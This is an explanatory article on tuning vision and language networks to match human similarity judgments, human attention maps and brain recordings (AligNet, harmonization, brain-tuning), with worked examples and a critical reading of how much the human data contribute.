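The gains were largest on tests with broad categories. One test requires the classifier to sort photographs into 13 groups, using test photographs from classes it has not seen, such as new breeds of dog. Five-shot accuracy on this test rose from 65.3% to 71.9%. On a collection of textures, the accuracy of two other versions of CLIP fell by about a percentage point. Networks trained on ImageNet labels improved only on the tests with broad categories and showed no gain in anomaly detection. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that these networks lack some of the concepts people use, which a linear transformation cannot supply.

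As a control, they fitted the transformation to triplets whose "correct" answer was always one the person had not chosen. This either changed nothing or made the network considerably worse on later tasks, so the benefit seems to depend on what people chose.

### AligNet

A linear transformation changes only a network's final vectors. Retraining all the weights could do more, but the THINGS data cover only 1,854 photographs. Fine-tuning networks directly on the THINGS triplets nearly always made them worse at learning ImageNet classes from one example. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (*Nature*, November 2025) addresses the shortage of data with AligNet, a method in which one network learns to imitate people's similarity judgments and then labels as many new triplets as the researchers want.

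1. **Teacher.** The researchers fit a linear transformation to SigLIP-So400m, a large caption-trained network. The targets are not single human clicks but the probabilities that VICE, the Bayesian model of the THINGS choices, gives to the three possible answers. This raises the teacher's odd-one-out accuracy from 44.2% to 61.7%, against a noise ceiling of 67%.
2. **Clusters.** They compute the teacher's vectors for the 1.28 million training photographs in ImageNet and sort the photographs into clusters of similar vectors.
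3. **Triplets.** They draw ten million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another. For every triplet, the teacher supplies a soft label, which is the probability that each of the three pairs is the closest.
4. **Distillation.** They fine-tune other networks, the students, until their probabilities resemble the teacher's.

For one triplet, the distillation loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's probabilities p and the student's probabilities q:

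Σ p ln(p/q)

If the teacher gives the three pairs probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the loss is 0.39 − 0.08 − 0.11 = 0.20. The loss reaches zero when the student matches the teacher's probabilities, so the student also learns how uncertain each choice is. A hard label of 1, 0 and 0 would push the student towards complete confidence. A second term, λ‖θ − θ₀‖², keeps the student's weights θ close to their values θ₀ before fine-tuning, for much the same reason that gLocal protects neighbours.

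How the researchers draw the triplets matters a great deal. Students trained on completely random triplets did consistently worse on later tasks, but using the ImageNet classes instead of the clusters made almost no difference.

### Closer to the average person than people are

Before tuning, the students differed widely in how well they matched human similarity judgments, but tuning nearly eliminated the differences. On one set of photographs that people had arranged on a screen, the correlation with human similarities rose from 0.06 to 0.75 for ViT-B, trained on ImageNet labels, and from 0.49 to 0.74 for DINOv2. The researchers had not trained the networks on those judgments. ViT-B had placed photographs of lizards near plants and fruits, and tuning moved them towards other animals.

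The table shows agreement with the majority answer on the coarse triplets of *Levels*, each made up of three photographs from very different categories. The students in the middle column learned from a teacher without the human adjustment.

| Student | Before tuning | Unadjusted teacher | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 40.1% | 58.8% | 67.1% |
| ViT-B | 36.1% | 56.2% | 67.7% |
| ViT-L | 35.5% | 57.8% | 68.6% |
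| CapPa | 43.0% | 53.6% | 66.1% |
| DINOv1 | 52.4% | 55.9% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2 | 57.4% | 49.4% | 68.6% |
| SigLIP ViT-B | 46.9% | 51.7% | 68.5% |

All the tuned students scored above the human level of 61.9%, which is possible because a network can learn to give the most popular answer every time. If 70% of people would pick the canoe in some triplet and 30% the dog, a network that always picks the canoe matches the majority of five people 84% of the time. A randomly chosen person matches the majority of five others only 63% of the time. The tuned networks are therefore good models of the average participant, but they don't necessarily behave like any individual participant.

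Averaged over the seven students, the score rises from 44.5% to 54.7% with the unadjusted teacher (middle column) and to 67.5% with the adjusted one. Human judgments therefore account for a little over half of the total gain on coarse triplets. The rest comes from the teacher, which had learned from captions that people wrote, and from how the researchers chose the triplets. DINOv2 got worse with the unadjusted teacher, presumably because that teacher scored only 50.2%.

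On fine triplets, whose photographs all come from one category, the adjustment added only about three percentage points on average. The tuned students reached 58.9% to 62.9%, below the 65.9% agreement among people. For ratings of fruits, furniture and vegetables, AligNet did no better than the other ways of adjusting a network. The THINGS triplets contain little information about fine distinctions, so it is perhaps surprising that the human data helped with them at all.

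For some networks, the compute-intensive retraining was hardly necessary. A linear transformation alone brought CapPa, DINOv2 and SigLIP to 66–68% on coarse triplets, about as high as AligNet did, but it brought the three networks trained on ImageNet labels to only 41–46%. This fits the earlier suspicion that such networks lack some of the features people use, and shows that retraining can supply them.

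The tuned networks were also unsure about the triplets that people found hard. A network's uncertainty was measured as the entropy of its three probabilities, −Σ p ln p, which is 0.39 for probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and 1.10 when all three are equal. Tuning greatly increased the correlation between this uncertainty and people's response times on coarse triplets. The correlation was at most 0.18 before tuning and 0.48 to 0.51 afterwards according to the paper's main text, though its supplement describes the later values as close to 0.4.

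Another experiment used pairs of photographs from one ImageNet class on which the students of the adjusted and unadjusted teachers disagreed most. The student of the unadjusted teacher seemed to separate photographs by superficial properties, such as whether they were in colour. Every participant agreed more often with the student of the adjusted teacher.

### Does human-like similarity help a network generalise?

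If people's similarity judgments reflect what matters about objects, a network that shares them should need fewer examples and cope better with unfamiliar pictures. AligNet's results on ordinary machine-learning tasks seem to support this. With one labelled example per class, tuning improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset, and DINOv2's accuracy on breeds of cats and dogs rose 2.7-fold. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to mislabel, all the networks improved, by up to 9.5 percentage points. They also improved on all four BREEDS tests, in which a classifier learns a category such as "dog" from some breeds and is tested on others.

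Most of the one-shot improvement came from a strong teacher and well-chosen triplets rather than from human judgments. Students of the unadjusted teacher did nearly as well on these tests as students of the adjusted one. The remaining advantage was small but statistically significant and consistent across networks and datasets. Headline comparisons with the untuned networks therefore overstate what human similarity contributes.

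The human judgments may matter more on BREEDS. The teacher network itself improved there after tuning, and some students overtook it on one of the tests, which would be odd if they were only copying its existing abilities. However, these tests require less generalization than they appear to. Although the classifier has not seen the test breeds, the underlying network has, because AligNet draws its triplets from all of ImageNet. Having seen the photographs is probably not the whole explanation for the gains, since networks originally trained on ImageNet also improved.

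A network trained from random weights on AligNet triplets alone did almost as well as the other tuned networks on the THINGS triplets and on two of the BREEDS tests. But its one-shot accuracy on ImageNet was about 27%, compared with 56% for a SigLIP network of the same size. Learning human-like groups apparently helps a lot with recognising broad categories but much less with telling 1,000 classes apart.

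Other evidence comes from networks that nobody had tuned to match human judgments. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, compared 491 vision models and found a U-shaped relationship between agreement with people and learning from a few examples. The models that agreed most and those that agreed least both learned better than those in between. The researchers had predicted this shape from information theory. A simplified case with two possible answers shows how it can arise. If a network agrees with people 90% of the time, its answer leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about theirs. If it agrees 10% of the time, it leaves the same amount, because one can reverse its answers. At 50%, it leaves a full bit, so its answer gives no information about theirs.

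The most human-like models also coped better with misleading natural pictures and with changes in the type of picture. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that agreement with people is often sufficient for these benefits but not necessary. More human-like models are not always better, as the left-hand side of the U shows. Existing models also differ in many other ways, such as their training data, so comparing them cannot show that human-like similarity causes the good performance. Tuning experiments can show this, but so far they have reproduced only one side of the U. Fitting CLIP to answers that people had rejected did not help it.

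A second line of experiments tunes networks on human judgments of how similar two images look. According to *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025), Sundaram and others found in 2024 that networks tuned this way did better at counting objects, finding other pictures of a particular object and dividing an image into its parts. The benefits therefore extend beyond broad categories, but they may depend on choosing human data that suit the task.

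Tuning can also do harm. After AligNet, SigLIP networks became slightly worse at recognising objects in noisy or blurred photographs and in drawings and sculptures. SigLIP2, a newer and stronger network, gained little accuracy or lost some on unusual versions of ImageNet. DINOv1 agreed less with people about which of two distorted patches looks closer to the original, a judgment that depends on visual detail. The AligNet paper adds that human judgments contain contradictions and vary between cultures, so perfect agreement may not always be desirable. A network tuned on THINGS learns the groupings of American crowdworkers, which may not suit the people who will use it.

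### Training a network to use the same parts of a picture

Harmonization uses a different kind of human data. It does not tell a network which objects are alike, but which parts of a photograph people consider important for recognising the object. Fel and colleagues took these from the ClickMe game and added a term to ordinary training on ImageNet labels:

L = L_labels + λ₁ Σ ‖z(P_k(g))⁺ − z(P_k(h))⁺‖ + λ₂‖θ‖²

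Here g is the network's importance map for a photograph and h is the human one. P_k produces smaller and blurrier copies of a map, so the two maps have to match in outline as well as in detail. z rescales each copy to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the plus sign replaces negative values with 0.

Because of the rescaling, only the pattern of values matters. A four-pixel human map of (0, 0, 0, 4) and a network map of (0, 0, 0, 40) both become (0, 0, 0, 1.73), so the difference between them is zero. A network map of (40, 0, 0, 0), which highlights the wrong pixel, gives a difference of 2.45.

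Harmonization raised a vision transformer's agreement with human maps from 28.7% to 72.6% and made it 4% more accurate on ImageNet. A smaller network, EfficientNet-B0, gained a lot of agreement but hardly any accuracy. The harmonized transformer also came closer to people in the timed experiment with partly hidden animals, although it had not been trained on that task. These results count against the idea that accuracy and human-likeness must trade off.

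Harmonized networks also predicted the activity of IT neurons better than other networks did. Linsley and colleagues tested six architectures and found the advantage in both monkeys, but the harmonized networks still explained only 50 to 60% of the variance. The two kinds of network made different predictions about what drives the neurons. In a harmonized ResNet-50, the most important features were parts of faces, arms and heads, while in an ordinary one they included backgrounds and edges.

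Faces may partly explain this success, since the electrodes were in face-selective areas and ClickMe players often marked animals' faces. Harmonization could therefore have pushed the networks towards the features these neurons respond to most strongly. Linsley and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of neurons could bias the results. Recordings from other parts of IT would show whether the benefit is general. In a later review, Linsley and colleagues report that harmonized networks also respond to adversarial attacks in a more human-like way.

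### Tuning language models towards or away from the brain

Researchers can also train networks directly on brain recordings. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) trained versions of three small language models (BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B) to match brain activity either more or less closely. They used fMRI data from eight people who read a chapter of a Harry Potter novel and six who read stories from a radio programme.

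To make a model worse at predicting the brain, researchers attached a regression that predicts fMRI responses from the model's vectors. Training adjusts the regression to reduce its prediction error, and adjusts the model so that its vectors increase that error. The model also continues to train on predicting words in the same text, so that it does not lose its language ability.

A control model went through the same procedure with the fMRI images shuffled, so they no longer corresponded to the text and there was no real brain information to remove. Merlin and Toneva compared the two models only where they predicted words about equally well but differed significantly in how well they predicted held-out brain data. A third model was instead trained to predict the brain data better.

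They then tested how much linguistic information simple classifiers could extract from the models' vectors, using more than 200 datasets on grammar, meaning, reasoning and other aspects of language. Overall, the models tuned away from the brain did significantly worse than the controls. The difference was clear for BERT and Llama, but narrowly missed significance for GPT-2 on the Harry Potter data (p = 0.055). It was inconsistent for GPT-2 on the radio stories, where the procedure had removed less brain information. No individual area, such as grammar or meaning, showed a significant difference when averaged over all the models and datasets.

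Merlin and Toneva conclude that a match with the brain is necessary for linguistic competence, but a weaker reading seems safer. Brain responses to a story depend on its word meanings and grammar, so training a model to discard whatever predicts those responses will also remove some information about both. The model would probably also do worse if it were trained to discard whatever predicts human ratings of word meaning. The shuffled control rules out damage from the training procedure, but it cannot show that brain data are special.

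Tuning models towards brain activity gives more direct evidence of a benefit. The brain-tuned models beat the controls in every setting, with significant advantages on grammar and meaning. They also beat the original models, which had no extra training, in most settings but not all. *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (2024) describes a similar method for speech models, and Merlin and Toneva report that it significantly improved performance on tasks about meaning. Speech models may have more to gain because they learn from sound and start with less information about meaning.

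### Similarity and goals

These experiments tested whether networks label photographs correctly, pick the same odd one out as people, or carry information about grammar, but none measured what a system is trying to achieve. Merlin and Toneva mention the suggestion that brain-like language models may be safer and more trustworthy, but they tested only language ability. Even a perfect odd-one-out score would not reveal a system's goals, since systems with opposite goals can agree on which things are alike.

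Human-like similarity could matter indirectly for safety. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* links how easily people can interpret a vision model's features to how well the model matches human similarity judgments between broad categories, but not to how well it matches them on fine visual detail. This is a correlation across existing models, but it suggests that tuning like AligNet's could make networks easier to inspect. Human-like similarity might also affect how a network extends a rule to new cases. A household robot that has learned not to hurt dogs and cats would be more likely to avoid hurting a rabbit if its network represents rabbits as more similar to dogs and cats than to soft toys. To test this, researchers would have to teach the same rule to tuned and untuned networks and compare their behavior in cases the training examples did not cover.
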